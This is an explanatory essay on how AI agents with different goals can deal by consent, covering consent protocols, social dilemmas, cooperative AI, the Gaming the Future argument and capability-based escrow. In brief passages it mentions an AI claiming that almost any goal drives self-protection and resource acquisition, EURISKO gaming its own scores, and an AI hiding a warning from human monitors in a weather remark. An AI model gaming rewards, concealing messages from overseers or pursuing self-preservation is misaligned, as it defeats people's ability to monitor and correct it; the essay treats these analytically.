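# Voluntary interaction among AI agents with different goals

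## What it means for unlike agents to interact by consent

An interaction is voluntary if every party accepts it and could have refused. Markets, treaties and joint projects depend on voluntary interaction. AI systems now bargain, buy and book on people's behalf, sometimes dealing with AI systems that other companies built for other customers. Researchers in computer science, economics and law study what makes such dealings reliable when the parties want different things.

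Suppose a woman will sell her used bicycle for no less than 40, and a man will pay up to 60 for it. Each uses software to negotiate. An *agent* is a system, artificial or human, that chooses actions in pursuit of goals, and a *principal* is the person or organisation on whose behalf an agent acts. Here the two programs are the agents, and the seller and buyer are their principals. An agent's *outside option* is what it gets if it refuses or leaves. If the talks fail, the seller still has a bicycle worth 40 to her and the buyer still has his money. Outside options can change during the talks. If a shop offers the seller 50, her agent should stop considering anything lower.

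The *participation constraint*, which economists also call individual rationality, is the condition that each agent expects to do at least as well by taking part as it would with its outside option. At a price *p*, the seller gains *p* − 40 and the buyer gains 60 − *p*, so both constraints hold for any price from 40 to 60. The two gains add up to 20 at any price, even at 30, where the buyer gains 30 and the seller loses 10. The seller's agent should refuse that price, so a positive total is too weak a test. *Meet the Players*, a chapter of the book *Gaming the Future*, uses a stricter test, in which a change is *Pareto-preferred* if someone prefers it and nobody disprefers it. A sale at 40 passes, since the buyer is better off by 20 and the seller is no worse off.

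This test suits *heterogeneous* agents, those that differ in goals, abilities, design or owner, because nobody has to compare one party's gain with another's. The chapter makes the same argument about minds very unlike human ones, on the grounds that their choices reveal their preferences and may be the only evidence of those preferences.

The test does not determine a single price, though, since both 41 and 59 pass. A reader's comment on the chapter extends this point with the Ultimatum Game, in which one player proposes a split of ten tokens and the other either accepts it or rejects it, leaving both with nothing. An agent that always accepts a 9–1 split can expect never to be offered a better one. So an agent can have good reason to refuse a deal that is better for it than no deal, and a refusal does not prove that there was nothing to gain.

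### What consent requires of a protocol

Agents interact through a *protocol*, the shared rules for which messages and actions they may use and in what order. An acceptance counts as consent only if the protocol ensures that an agent can refuse and lose nothing but the deal, that both sides know the terms, that each agent has authority to bind its principal, and that each knows how to leave.

Suppose the marketplace charges the buyer 5 for walking away. His agent now does better to accept any price up to 65, and a sale at 63 leaves him 3 worse off than if nobody had approached him. A threat works in the same way. Some services charge people who decline behavioural advertising, and the EDPB (2024), the board of EU data protection authorities, concluded that such a fee must not be so high that it inhibits a free choice. Guidance from the European Commission seems stricter, requiring that people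 be able to refuse or withdraw consent "without being at a disadvantage". Under the same guidance, consent is not free where there is a clear imbalance, as between employer and employee. The stricter rule seems the better default between software agents, since a protocol designer can usually eliminate the charge for refusing.

Current agent protocols do worse at making terms known. *Anumati* (Kadaboina, 2026) examines two widely used protocols. Agent2Agent lets agents find and call one another, and the Model Context Protocol connects an agent to tools and data. Both can establish whether a caller may use a data-analysis service, but neither has a standard place to state whether the caller may keep the results or pass them to a third agent. Both also lack a way to block calls until the caller has processed a new version of the terms.

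Even terms that both sides have seen can mean different things to them. Older agent languages gave each type of message a fixed meaning, but most current agents use ordinary prose. *Agentifying Agentic AI* (Dignum and Dignum, 2025) gives the example of someone who wants to avoid a visitor and has his agent ask the host's agent when the visitor arrives. He wants the host's agent to look up the time, but it might instead ask the visitor and explain that he had asked.

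Authority is a difficult issue because the law can bind people to deals they did not intend. Under the US Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, as Kadaboina reads it, a contract made by an electronic agent binds the human principal even if the human never knew of it. A bicycle buyer whose agent signs at 70 may therefore owe 70. Delegation makes the limits of an agent's authority harder to see. Apeiron (2025), in *Responsible Autonomy for Hybrid Intelligence*, imagines a person who lets an agent send meeting invitations and lets other agents forward them. If one of these agents then invites somebody the person did not want there, it is unclear whether the original permission covered that invitation.

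Apeiron, Dell'Anna and colleagues (2025), in *Model and Mechanisms of Consent for Responsible Autonomy*, model consent as a record that moves between states. It begins in negotiation and becomes active once the parties agree. It then ends when the parties honour it, when one of them violates or withdraws it, or when it expires unused. Withdrawing consent, like granting it, takes an observable act, so neither side can change the arrangement without the other knowing. A parent who lends a child the car and then falls asleep has not withdrawn permission. The model is useful for the bicycle sale because it separates withdrawal from violation. A buyer's agent withdraws if it cancels under an agreed cancellation rule, but violates the agreement if it just stops paying.

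### When an acceptance is not consent

A protocol can formally meet all four conditions and still collect acceptances that mean little. The computer scientist Munindar Singh gives the fullest account of why this happens in systems of software agents. His *Consent as a Foundation for Responsible Autonomy* (2022) treats consent as both a state of mind and a public act. It is hard to see how a state of mind alone could give anyone else a permission, and treating consent as only an act would leave no room for consent given by mistake.

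He lists nine criteria and sorts them into three groups, using a scheme from the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. The first group concerns the act of consent, which must be observable by others, free of coercion and based on true and complete beliefs. The second concerns the mind of the consenting party, who must be fit to decide, intend to consent and be paying attention. The third concerns the setting. The consenting party must meet legal requirements such as age and must not be under the other side's power, and the other side must not have lied to it. A protocol can check a few of these directly, such as a visible signature or an age limit, but it can't determine from an acceptance message whether the buyer's agent has true beliefs about the bicycle.

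Singh's examples of misused consent come mostly from the computing industry. Under the industry's standard practice, "notice and choice", a company need only disclose what it will do with people's information and obtain their agreement. The practice spread because it is easy to implement. It led to software licences that users must click through before a program will start, and to websites that demand users accept tracking. Users cannot negotiate the terms or work out how companies will combine and analyse their data, so they accept whatever is on the screen. Singh also discusses John Locke, who held that a person tacitly consents to a government by living in its territory. The political theorist Hanna Pitkin objected that this makes consent meaningless, since people who consent and people who do not end up under the same rule. The same objection applies to a platform that counts an agent's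 mere presence as agreement to its rules.

Kadaboina thinks software could consent better than people do. In a system he built to record which version of a company's terms each user had accepted, the median user spent under four seconds on the acceptance screen. An AI agent can read every clause, and his proposed protocol requires it to record for each one whether it understood and whether it objects, then to cite the relevant clause before each action. In a demonstration with two agents running on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, the calling agent's own check blocked a request to profile customers' behaviour, which the terms prohibited, and allowed a statistical analysis.

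This improves on a tick-box, but it is better evidence of attention than of understanding, since the agent itself writes the entry recording that it understood. The protocol also calls for new consent when the agent's model, tools or instructions change, because the system that agreed may no longer be the one that acts. The agent has to report the change itself, and Kadaboina acknowledges that the other side cannot verify the report.

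### Why mutual gain is not enough

Suppose all of this goes well and the two agents settle on 50, so that each principal stands to gain 10. The protocol requires payment before delivery, and the buyer's agent pays. The seller's agent can hand over the bicycle, which leaves its principal 10 better off, or keep both the bicycle and the money, which leaves her 50 better off. If nothing else is at stake, she gains more if it keeps both. A buyer's agent that expects this will not pay, and a sale that both sides wanted does not happen. Requiring delivery before payment would create the same problem with the buyer, who could keep both his money and a bicycle worth 60 to him.

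*Meet the Players* tells the same story about ten shekels and a gourd, and quotes Thomas Hobbes's line that "the bonds of words are too weak". The chapter's remedy is escrow, in which a third party or a program holds the money until the seller proves delivery. The example assumes that the traders are strangers who will never meet again and have no court to turn to. Trade between short-lived software agents could fit that description, though most human trade does not.

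If the two sides must act at the same time, the sale has the structure of the *Prisoner's Dilemma*, the standard example of a *social dilemma*, in which each agent gains by not cooperating, though all would be better off if all cooperated. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang et al., 2026) uses a version with small numbers. In each cell, the first number is agent A's payoff and the second is agent B's.

| | B cooperates | B defects |
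|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| A defects | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Two agents, A and B, each start with 1. An agent that cooperates gives up 1, and the other agent gains 2. To *defect* is to take the selfish action in such a game or, more broadly, to break an agreement. If B cooperates, A gets 3 by defecting and 2 by cooperating. If B defects, A gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defecting is better for A either way, and B faces the same choice. An *equilibrium* is a set of strategies in which no agent can gain by changing only its own strategy. The only equilibrium here is mutual defection. Mutual cooperation is Pareto-preferred because each agent would get 2 instead of 1, but it is not an equilibrium because either agent could get 3 by defecting.

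The participation constraint fails here. If refusing to deal leaves each agent with 1, the payoff from mutual defection, both should consent to a plan of mutual cooperation, which would give each of them 2. But if one keeps to the plan and the other defects, the honest agent gets 0, less than it would have had by refusing. Its consent was sound given that it expected the other to cooperate, but that expectation was wrong.

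This reasoning assumes that the payoff table is complete. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016), a paper on agents that can read each other's code, states that if defecting also damages an agent's reputation, the table must already include that damage. When the table is complete, current AI systems behave much as the theory predicts. Tewolde and colleagues had six large language models play four social dilemmas, each once per pairing, with no mechanism to support cooperation, and the models defected throughout.

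### Four ways for consent to fail

The field that studies these problems is called cooperative AI. Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues set out its agenda in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020), calling for AI research that helps people and machines find ways to improve their joint welfare. They divide the abilities that cooperation needs into understanding, communication, commitment and institutions. Each area corresponds to a way consent can go wrong, though they did not write the paper as a theory of consent.

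Agents that don't understand each other may refuse deals they would want or accept deals they have misread. In Dafoe and colleagues' example, one researcher insists on a particular problem but would like company, while another will work on anything as long as they work together. If the second doesn't know which problem the first prefers, she may choose the wrong one, leaving both worse off. A buyer's agent makes the same kind of mistake if it wrongly believes the seller's minimum price is 65.

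Communication can fix this when interests agree, but much less reliably when they conflict. The seller's agent has a reason to claim that its minimum is 55, and the buyer's agent to claim that its maximum is 45. If both keep bluffing, there is no sale. If one believes the other, it consents based on a falsehood, which fails Singh's test of honesty.

A failure of commitment comes after the agreement. The players in a Prisoner's Dilemma already have all the relevant information, so better understanding and more talk would change nothing. A *credible commitment* would help. This is a promise that others have reason to believe because breaking it is impossible or would not benefit the agent that made it. Suppose A can bind itself to cooperate if and only if B does. B then gets 2 if it cooperates and 1 if it defects, so it cooperates.

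Dafoe and colleagues define institutions broadly as the rules that govern an interaction, from informal norms to courts. Without institutions, there may be nobody to establish whom an agent represents or to act when it breaks a promise. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI and Governance*, a 2024 report from a research retreat, compares AI agents with people and companies, which a government can govern only if it can identify them and can track and respond to what they do. AI agents will need new infrastructure for both.

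Two problems lie partly outside this scheme. The first is the "vertical" problem of aligning a machine's goals with its principal's. Dafoe and colleagues leave this mostly to research on AI alignment, taking each agent's preferences as given and concentrating on "horizontal" coordination between principals. Consent through an agent needs both, since an agent with the wrong goals can agree to terms its principal would have rejected. The second problem is that cooperation can hurt an *outsider*, someone whom an interaction affects and whose agreement nobody sought. Bidders who collude in an auction all consent, but the seller gets a lower price. Singh holds that ideally anyone whom an action may harm should consent to it, and gives the example of an agent that posts a photograph of its user with her friends. That rule is workable for photographs, but in the bicycle case it would let every disappointed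 rival buyer veto the sale.

### Four views and three questions of fact

People who think about AI agents disagree about how much consent can do, and their positions fall roughly into four views:

- Enforced rules of consent are enough. If agents can reliably refuse, and cannot take what others have not offered, they can trade to mutual benefit whatever their values.
- The rules must also make cooperation pay, through devices such as contracts and mediators, so that even a purely selfish agent does better by keeping its word.
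- Consent needs public institutions around it, to identify agents, settle disputes and hold somebody liable.
- Consent cannot protect a much weaker party, because a strong enough agent can outwit it, threaten it or leave it with no tolerable alternative.

Much of the disagreement depends on three questions of fact. One is whether AI agents accept only deals that serve their principals. If they often sign at 70 when the limit is 60, a right to refuse protects people much less than proponents of the first view suppose. Worse results for people with weaker agents would support the fourth view. Another question is whether agents keep agreements that they are free to leave. The more of them do so unprompted, the fewer incentives to cooperate are needed. The third is how these agreements affect people who never consented to them. Neither a right to refuse nor a well-designed contract between two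 agents gives outsiders any say, so serious harm to them would be the best argument for public institutions.

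## The view that agents can share rules of consent without sharing values

Mark Miller, Christine Peterson and Allison Duettmann make the fullest case for the first view in *Gaming the Future*, a book they published on Substack. They believe that people and machines can get along without agreeing on what is good, as long as nobody can force a deal on anyone else. Miller designs programming languages for secure dealings between programs. Peterson co-founded the Foresight Institute, a technology organisation where Duettmann also works. In 2024 Duettmann began posting a revised edition of the book on the forum LessWrong.

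### From different values to a rule of consent

The argument in *Meet the Players* starts from the fact that people want different things. Some want a pristine garden and others want to explore new worlds, and the paper predicts that such differences will widen. It draws on the economist Robin Hanson, who thinks that values drift faster as social change speeds up. Hanson has also described an economy of emulated human brains that run at different speeds, make temporary copies of themselves and care less about art, sex and parenting. AI systems that were never human could be stranger still. A plan that needs everyone to share one set of values would therefore get harder to carry out over time.

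Goodwill doesn't solve this. People who follow the Golden Rule treat others as they would like to be treated themselves, which goes wrong when the others like different things. The chapter prefers the Silver Rule, under which people only avoid doing to others what they would not want done to themselves. But they still have to guess what others mind, and their guesses get worse as minds become less alike. Agents can find out by asking for consent instead.

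The next premise concerns *utility*, a number that represents how much an agent values an outcome. Adding one agent's utility to another's requires a common unit, and the authors doubt that one exists for very different minds. Their last premise is that agents tend to consent only to what they expect will benefit them. From this they infer that steps to which everyone consents will tend to be Pareto-preferred, and that a society built on consent therefore gradually improves by its members' own standards.

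Both editions call this a rule of thumb. The original, the Foresight Institute's *2. OVERVIEW*, describes directions that "tend to be better for everyone by their own standards". In the newer edition, Duettmann describes directions that "benefit without harming". The older wording seems safer, since an agent that misjudges a deal can consent to its own loss.

### Alice, Bob and the plan with a positive total

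*Meet the Players* sets the argument out in a diagram. A dot in the middle stands for the world as it is. Alice prefers worlds higher up, and Bob prefers worlds further to the right. Both are better off in the upper right quarter, so they can get there by agreement. A diagonal line runs through the dot from upper left to lower right. In every world above that line, Alice and Bob's gains and losses add up to a positive total, including some worlds where one loses and the other gains more.

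The diagonal depends on the units used to measure utility. Take a world in which Alice gains 2 and Bob loses 5, for a total of −3. If Alice's utility is measured in units a tenth the size, she gains 20 and the total becomes 15, though nothing about the world has changed. The upper right quarter is the same on any scale, because it depends only on whether each of them prefers the new world to the present one. The chapter therefore uses only the quarter for very different minds.

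The chapter argues that even when a comparison is possible, acting on it without consent is dangerous. Suppose Alice would gain 5 from a plan and Bob would lose 2, and she intends to go ahead because the total is positive. If Bob can stop her by striking first and would lose only 1 by doing so, he does better to strike than to wait. Alice can work this out too, so she has a reason to weaken Bob before he acts. The chapter calls this a *Hobbesian trap*, in which two sides fight because each expects the other to attack. The fight can easily destroy more than the 3 that the plan would have added. If Alice can show that she reliably leaves Bob free to refuse, he has less reason to strike.

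The Foresight Institute's *9. WELCOME NEW PLAYERS* applies the same reasoning to AI. If a country with nuclear weapons believes that a rival will soon have an AI able to take over the world, it has a reason to attack first, even if no such AI is possible. On this argument, a plan to build a single ruling AI is dangerous well before anyone finds out whether the AI has good values.

A rule of consent would block Alice's plan if Bob got nothing in return, even though she would gain 5 and he would lose only 2. But if she can pay him 3, she is still 2 ahead and he is 1 ahead, so both should agree. *Comparative Ecology* (Miller and Drexler, 1988) discusses a related principle from the legal scholar Richard Epstein, who would let a government take property only if it gave back benefits of equal or greater value. If the taking produces a net benefit, there is enough to compensate the owner. If full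 compensation is impossible, the owner's loss exceeds the benefits. Epstein's principle still allows force, so it is weaker than a rule of consent. Both work best when money can make up for the loss, and neither helps if Bob would lose something that Alice can't replace.

Under the authors' rule, a deal needs consent only from the people it involves. The full diagram has more than seven billion dimensions, one for each person, but any one deal involves only a few of them. Carol and Dave can trade without having heard of Alice and Bob. The authors call this *voluntary independence*, and it keeps their rule from giving everyone a veto over everything. If Bob turns down one arrangement, others can still go ahead elsewhere. This independence depends on their claim that most of what people do has no strong connection to most other people.

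### Why agents would keep to the rule

*2. Skim the Manual* (Duettmann, 2025) argues that a strong agent may respect a refusal, even when it could profit by ignoring it, because consent can become a *Schelling point*. A Schelling point, named after the economist Thomas Schelling, is an option that people converge on without communicating because each expects the others to find it obvious. For example, suppose two players each write down a claim to part of $100. If the claims add up to $100 or less, both get what they claimed, and otherwise both get nothing. Most people would write $50. For similar reasons, countries that are tired of fighting over land often settle on a river as the border.

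A Schelling point can survive even if nobody thinks it ideal. Both sides of American politics would like to rewrite the US Constitution, but it stands because each fears what the other might gain from a constitutional convention. Duettmann thinks consent is becoming a Schelling point for civilisation as a whole. An agent might sometimes gain by violating consent, but doing so would weaken a norm that also protects it from everyone else.

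That reasoning applies only to agents that have something to fear from the others. A single dominant power could override refusals without consequences, so the authors want a *multipolar* world, one with many centres of power, none much stronger than the rest combined. Duettmann's model is the Peace of Westphalia, which ended the Thirty Years' War in 1648. It let each state decide religious practice within its own borders and gave outside powers a duty to defend the settlement. She wants arrangements among AI systems and people to correct themselves in the same way, with the others joining forces against any party that starts to become too powerful.

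As evidence that the rule has worked so far, she points to a long decline in violence and a fall in extreme poverty from about nine in ten people around 1820 to about one in ten in 2015. These figures fit her account but are weak evidence for it, because states that tax and police people without asking each of them also grew over those two centuries and may be partly responsible.

A more serious difficulty is that Schelling points have to be easy to see. Everyone can tell which side of a river they are on, but people disagree about whether a fee for refusing makes consent unfree. Duettmann accepts that some exceptions to the rule are warranted, but shows how they spread. A 1976 exception lets the US government override citizens' rights in an emergency. In 2020, 35 such emergencies were active, and the president renewed each one annually. The rule may work better in software than in politics,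 since a program either has permission to use a file or does not.

### A split worth refusing

In reply to the reader who raised the Ultimatum Game under *Meet the Players*, the author agrees that a 9–1 split can be worth refusing. The author holds that voluntary cooperation should be the overall strategy "whether or not it leads to pareto-preferred outcomes", and considers it a bonus that it often does. The argument then depends much less on the gains from trade and more on avoiding conflict.

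The chapter had already discussed such refusals, mostly as a human habit. People compare themselves with others and reject deals that seem unfair, and the authors expect envy to make less sense among minds that cannot compare utilities. But they concede in a footnote that Bob could still work out what Alice wants and hold out for a better deal, which doesn't require envy. If the proposer knows that the other player rejects anything below 4, its best offer is 4, and the refusals have earned the other player 3 extra tokens. The proposer can be stubborn too, and if it never offers more than 3 to a player that never takes less than 4, they lose all ten tokens every time they meet.

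An even split is an obvious point of agreement, as $50 is in Duettmann's game, because both players are counting the same tokens. Two very different minds that exchange, say, computing time for the use of some land have no equal split to converge on. They could use the market price if many others trade the same things, but a one-off deal has no such price. So the premise that nobody can compare the parties' utilities makes consent attractive, but it also makes it harder for the parties to agree on how to share what they gain.

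### Markets inside computers

Duettmann credits the book's key ideas to Miller's work with the engineer Eric Drexler, and many of them appear in papers the two men published in 1988. Those papers start from a problem about knowledge that would exist even if everyone wanted the same things. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, Hayek (1945) asked how an economy can best use knowledge "initially dispersed among all the people". No planner has all of this knowledge, because it exists only as what Hayek called "dispersed bits of incomplete and frequently contradictory knowledge" held by different people. Duettmann gives the example of sending a parcel. The sender and the clerk at the counter need to share only an address and a price, so the clerk needn't know that the parcel is a birthday present for the sender's father, nor the sender anything about trucks or flight schedules.

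Miller and Drexler (1988), in *Markets and Computation*, saw programmers running into Hayek's problem. One person could plan a whole early program, but as programs grew, one part would change data that another relied on, and the program would fail. Programmers responded by dividing software into *objects*, self-contained pieces that can send one another messages but cannot read or alter one another's contents. Miller and Drexler argued that with this protection, called *encapsulation*, computer science had reinvented property rights. An object can plan using what it holds because others can get information or access from it only by mutual consent.

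Miller and Drexler proposed going further and letting objects buy and sell. In an *agoric* system, named after the Greek word for a marketplace, the owners of storage and processors charge objects for using them, and the objects pass the cost on to their own customers. An object whose customers will pay for speed can rent space in fast, expensive memory, while others move to a cheap disk. *Incentive Engineering for Computational Resource Management* (Drexler and Miller 1988) sets out how to allocate processor time by auction and storage by negotiation. Simple programs seemed able to trade in such markets. Miller and Drexler cite Spencer Star, who had run auctions among software traders with simple decision rules and found the auctions about as efficient as laboratory markets with human traders.

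In the other 1988 paper, Miller and Drexler explain why they expected cooperation to spread in such a system. They compare markets with nature, where animals often get what they need by eating one another. Prey flee from predators, but sellers advertise to their customers, which suggests that both sides want the transaction. The difference comes from the rules. If encapsulation makes theft impossible, an object can get what another has only by offering something in return. Each trade is then a small improvement that leads towards a state in which no further trade would benefit both parties. Money allows many more of these trades than barter, which requires each side to happen to want what the other has.

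EURISKO, a program by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat, illustrates what can happen under worse rules. It evolved rules of thumb and gave more computing resources to those it scored as interesting. One reached the top score just by listing itself as a creator of other high-scoring rules. Miller and Drexler proposed making the rules of thumb pay for resources in a currency they could not create. A group that only rewarded one another would then run out of money without anyone having to detect the trick.

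They thought a market needs more than a ban on theft to work well. Fraud remains possible because no simple rule can recognise every broken promise in every language programs use. Careful buyers can drive out many cheats, and the authors expected successful objects to be "productive and wary". The paper leaves largely open the harder problems of monopolies, economic slumps and *public goods*, which benefit people whether or not they pay.

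The 1988 setting also carried less risk of harm than the one AI agents now work in. Miller and Drexler point out that programs trading processor time create nothing like air pollution, and that a program isn't hurt when it goes broke. But when agents buy goods or hire workers for people, their deals can affect outsiders, and the people they act for suffer if the agents do badly. The papers make a good case that markets can coordinate software, but a weaker one that a market among AI agents would be good for people.

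### What this would mean for AI alignment

People usually worry that a very capable AI will have goals different from ours and be able to act on them anyway. Miller, Peterson and Duettmann would focus on what the AI is able to do. In the Foresight Institute chapter on AI, they accept that almost any goal gives an AI a reason to protect itself and acquire resources, but they argue that this is harmless if it can get resources only from willing partners. They conclude that if AIs operate in a multipolar world where every interaction is voluntary, "we need not worry about their goal structure". They compare this approach to the US Constitution, whose designers set institutions to check one another rather than count on officials to be virtuous.

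This conclusion depends on demanding conditions. Computer security must hold however intelligent the attacker is, or an AI could take what others refuse to sell. Machines that can act physically must be placed so that they keep one another in check. No agent may grow so large that the rest of the world is "not much bigger", because the Schelling point could then collapse. Proponents also hope that people will keep enough to offer for advanced AI systems to want to trade with them. If these conditions failed, an AI's goals would matter as much as they do on the usual view.

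Even if they held, a person who delegates to an AI would still need it to do what she asked. Miller and Tulloh (2016), in *The Elements of Decision Alignment*, sort the ways a principal can influence an agent into six groups. Miller and Tulloh (2017), in slides also titled *The Elements of Decision Alignment*, apply them to parcels and programs:

| What the principal does | Sending a parcel | One program using another |
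|---|---|---|
| Select the agent | Choose a carrier with a good reputation | Use code from a trusted developer |
| Inspect how it works | Usually nothing | Check the code before running it |
| Limit what it can do | Hand over only the parcel | Restrict its access |
| Explain the request | Give the address and instructions | Define the request in shared terms |
| Reward cooperation | Pay | Train it towards a score, or pay it in a market |
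| Monitor the results | Track the parcel | Test it |

Each technique has gaps that another can cover. The worst actions for a principal are those that harm her and benefit the agent. Preventing all of them with rewards alone may be too expensive, and limits tight enough to prevent every harm would usually stop the agent from doing its job. Miller and Tulloh suggest limits that block the harmful actions an agent would profit from, leaving mostly harms it has no reason to cause. If a bicycle buyer gives his agent a single payment of up to 60 instead of access to his bank account, the agent can still choose a bad bicycle, but it cannot empty the account.

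Inspection and monitoring can support each other in the same way. In one of Miller and Tulloh's examples, a loop that runs one step too far looks fine to a reader but fails a simple test. Another piece of code misbehaves only when a variable equals 72374928. It passes every test, but a reader would question why that number was there.

Code inspection and monitoring look weakest for current AI. Miller and Tulloh describe an experiment by Ka-Ping Yee with voting machine software, about 400 lines of deliberately simple code containing three malicious bugs. Expert reviewers examined it intensely, and none found all three. A large language model is far harder to read than that code. The Foresight Institute chapter acknowledges that monitoring has problems too, and cites a study in which an AI that was not supposed to reveal bad news about Microsoft answered a question about the company's shares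 with a remark about clouds on the horizon. Human readers saw only a weather report, but a second AI worked out the warning. Limits on access depend much less on understanding what an agent is thinking, so this view relies heavily on software that can enforce them.

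## How software can let an agent refuse

An agent's limits are most reliable when it starts with no access and gets only what others choose to give it. Programmers build such software from *object capabilities*, which are unforgeable references that each name a resource and give the holder the right to use it. Habitat Chronicles' *What Are Capabilities?* (2017) traces the idea to a 1966 paper by the computer scientists Jack Dennis and Earl Van Horn.

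### References that double as permissions

*Distributed Electronic Rights in JavaScript* (Miller, Van Cutsem and Tulloh, 2013) describes a system in which an object can affect the rest of the world only through the references it holds, and it starts with no powerful ones. An object uses its right to another object by sending it a message, and if the message includes a reference to a third object, the receiver gets the right to use that one too. An agent that wants to read a calendar therefore needs a reference from someone who already has one, and the holder can refuse by doing nothing.

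Most computers instead keep an *access list* for each file or service, which names the users who may read or change it. A program runs with all the permissions of the person who started it. *Spritely Core* gives the example of Alisha, who wants to play solitaire. Once she starts the game, it can do anything she can do on that computer, including deleting her files. An access list has no way to record that she agreed only to a card game.

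Access lists and capabilities differ most in how permissions move between programs. *Comparing capability systems* (Karp and Miller, 2026) discusses a model in which access lists are the columns of a table and capabilities are its rows. The two schemes look alike in this table because it shows who may do what at one moment and leaves out how permissions move.

Suppose the bicycle buyer's agent hires a courier, whose own agent needs to know when the buyer will be at home. With an access list, the buyer's agent adds the courier to the people who may read the calendar, and the courier can then see the buyer's medical appointments too. With capabilities, the buyer's agent creates a new object that holds the calendar reference and reports only whether the buyer is free at a given hour next week. The courier's agent gets a reference only to the new object. It can't use that reference to reach the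 calendar, because objects can't read one another's contents.

The courier's agent can forward its reference to a driver, who can then ask the same question and nothing more. The buyer's agent can route their requests through a go-between, which programmers call a *caretaker*, and switch it off to end access for both the courier's agent and the driver at once. Karp notes that any capability system can use one. Switching it off does not erase what the courier has already learned. The buyer's agent may never find out that the driver had access. An access list would have shown this if the driver needed an entry on it.

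References are unforgeable only inside one secure system. Between computers, Miller and colleagues use web addresses that contain a random string too long to guess. Anyone who sees such an address gets the right it grants, but this protection is still much stronger than a notice asking agents to stay off a website, which works only if they obey it.

Miller and colleagues compare access lists to a village's rules about who may use a shared pasture and how. Such rules often succeed, but they work less well as the number of users and uses grows. Capabilities are closer to private property, since each holder decides alone whom to give access. They seem to suit agents that meet once better, though a company that wants to know exactly who can read its payroll may still prefer an access list.

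### An exchange through escrow

References are easy to copy, which is fine for a calendar but not for money. If Alice sends Bob a reference to her account, she can still spend what is in it. Miller and colleagues solve this with objects called purses, which a bank keeps. To pay Bob 10, Alice asks the bank for an empty purse, moves 10 into it and sends Bob a reference to it with her order. Bob can't tell whether the purse is real or whether Alice is about to empty it, so he asks the bank to move 10 from it into his own purse and sends the goods only after the bank confirms. The bank refuses if it has no record of the purse or if the purse holds less than 10.

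Bob is now safe, but Alice has paid before receiving anything. She could lose the 10 she paid, but no more, because Bob never had a reference to her main account.

Escrow protects both sides. Miller, Morningstar and Frantz (2000), in *Capability-Based Financial Instruments*, had argued that electronic commerce would stall if every new contract needed its own cryptography. They built an option contract among five mutually suspicious parties out of ordinary program objects, and the system supplied the cryptography automatically. The 2013 paper gives an exchange in 42 lines of code, again with five parties: Alice, Bob, an issuer of money, an issuer of shares, and an escrow agent. Alice wants to swap 10 in money for 7 of Bob's shares. It works like this:

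1. Alice puts 10 into a new purse at the money issuer and opens an empty purse for shares. Bob puts 7 shares into a new purse and opens an empty purse for money.
2. Each of them sends the escrow agent references to those two purses, the amount they want to receive, and a way to cancel.
3. The escrow agent asks Alice's money purse and Bob's money purse for the function that makes new purses, and checks that it gets the same function from both. It does the same with the two share purses.
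4. With those functions it makes two purses of its own, and moves Alice's money into one and Bob's shares into the other.
5. If both moves succeed before anyone cancels, it sends the money to Bob and the shares to Alice. If a move fails or somebody cancels first, it returns whatever it has taken.

The third step is needed because the escrow agent knows neither issuer. If it relied on Alice's purse alone, she could supply a fake that reported a deposit without moving any money, and get the shares for nothing. If it relied on Bob's alone, he could supply a fake that stole the 10. A shared function shows that Alice and Bob use the same issuer and currency, which is all the escrow agent needs to know.

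The escrow agent handles amounts in a similar way. It tries to take whatever Bob has asked for from Alice's purse, which holds only 10, so if he asks for 12, the transfer fails and the exchange stops. Miller and colleagues also wrote the code so that a cancellation can only stop the exchange. In a simpler version, Alice could have sent a cancellation that the program treated as a success, and received the shares without paying.

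Both sides also have to know that they are joining the same contract. Bob sends the code to a host, a third party that runs contracts, and gets back a token for each role. He passes one to Alice. She gives it to the host along with the code and role she expects, and the host rejects her if either doesn't match. This satisfies the condition that both sides know the terms, at least in the sense that both have the same text.

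The analysis covers cheating by Alice or Bob but assumes that the host and both issuers are honest. Miller and colleagues say that a full analysis would consider every combination. Escrow therefore replaces trust in a stranger with trust in a few intermediaries, which is worthwhile if thousands of other customers rely on the same ones.

A harder problem for the bicycle sale is that a program can't hold a bicycle. It can hold a digital title to one, but then somebody has to honour the title. In *Digital Path*, Miller and Stiegler suggest independent ratings of how likely a title is to be honoured, much like credit ratings. These could help a buyer choose among titles, but they wouldn't get him the bicycle if the seller kept it.

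### Getting what you asked for, or your deposit back

The escrow code protects Alice and Bob only if it has no bugs, and an auction or a loan would need different code. The software company Agoric therefore put the protection into a separate program called Zoe, which stands between traders and whatever contract they use. In *Offer Safety*, Sills (2020) presents Zoe as an answer to Hobbes's worry about who performs first.

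A trader sends Zoe some assets and a proposal stating what the trader gives, what it wants in return and when it may leave. Zoe keeps the assets and passes only the proposal to the contract, as Agoric's *Zoe Overview* describes. The contract determines who should get what and sends Zoe a request to move the assets. Agoric's *Offer Safety* describes a guarantee that each trader gets either at least what it wanted or a full refund. The guarantee is meant to hold even if the contract is "buggy or malicious", because the contract never holds the assets.

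Suppose the bicycle has a reliable digital title. The buyer offers 60 and wants the title, and the seller offers the title and wants 40. Here is how the rule treats four possible outcomes:

| What the contract tries to do | Buyer ends with | Seller ends with | Does the rule allow it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sell at 50 | Title and 10 | 50 | Yes |
| Cancel the sale | 60 | Title | Yes |
| Sell at 35 | Title and 25 | 35 | No, the seller wanted 40 |
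| Charge 60, pay the seller 40 and keep 20 | Title | 40 | Yes |

Offer safety is close to the participation constraint written as code. If both proposals state the true limits, neither side can end up worse off than if it had refused. The rule guarantees little else, as the last row shows. There, the contract has taken the entire gain from the sale, even though both traders got what they asked for. The buyer could protect himself by offering only 50, but then he would miss any sale at 55. The rule also leaves the choice of contract to the traders. Agoric's *Offer Enforcement* explains that a proposal does not specify whether the exchange happens by auction or by private trade.

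By default a trader can leave a trade whenever it likes, but it can also give up that freedom for a while, which makes some useful contracts possible. In Agoric's *Covered Call*, Alice offers 3 units of one currency for 7 of another and agrees not to leave before a deadline, so until then only the other side can refuse. She gets an invitation that she can pass to Bob, who may take the deal, let it lapse or sell the invitation to someone else.

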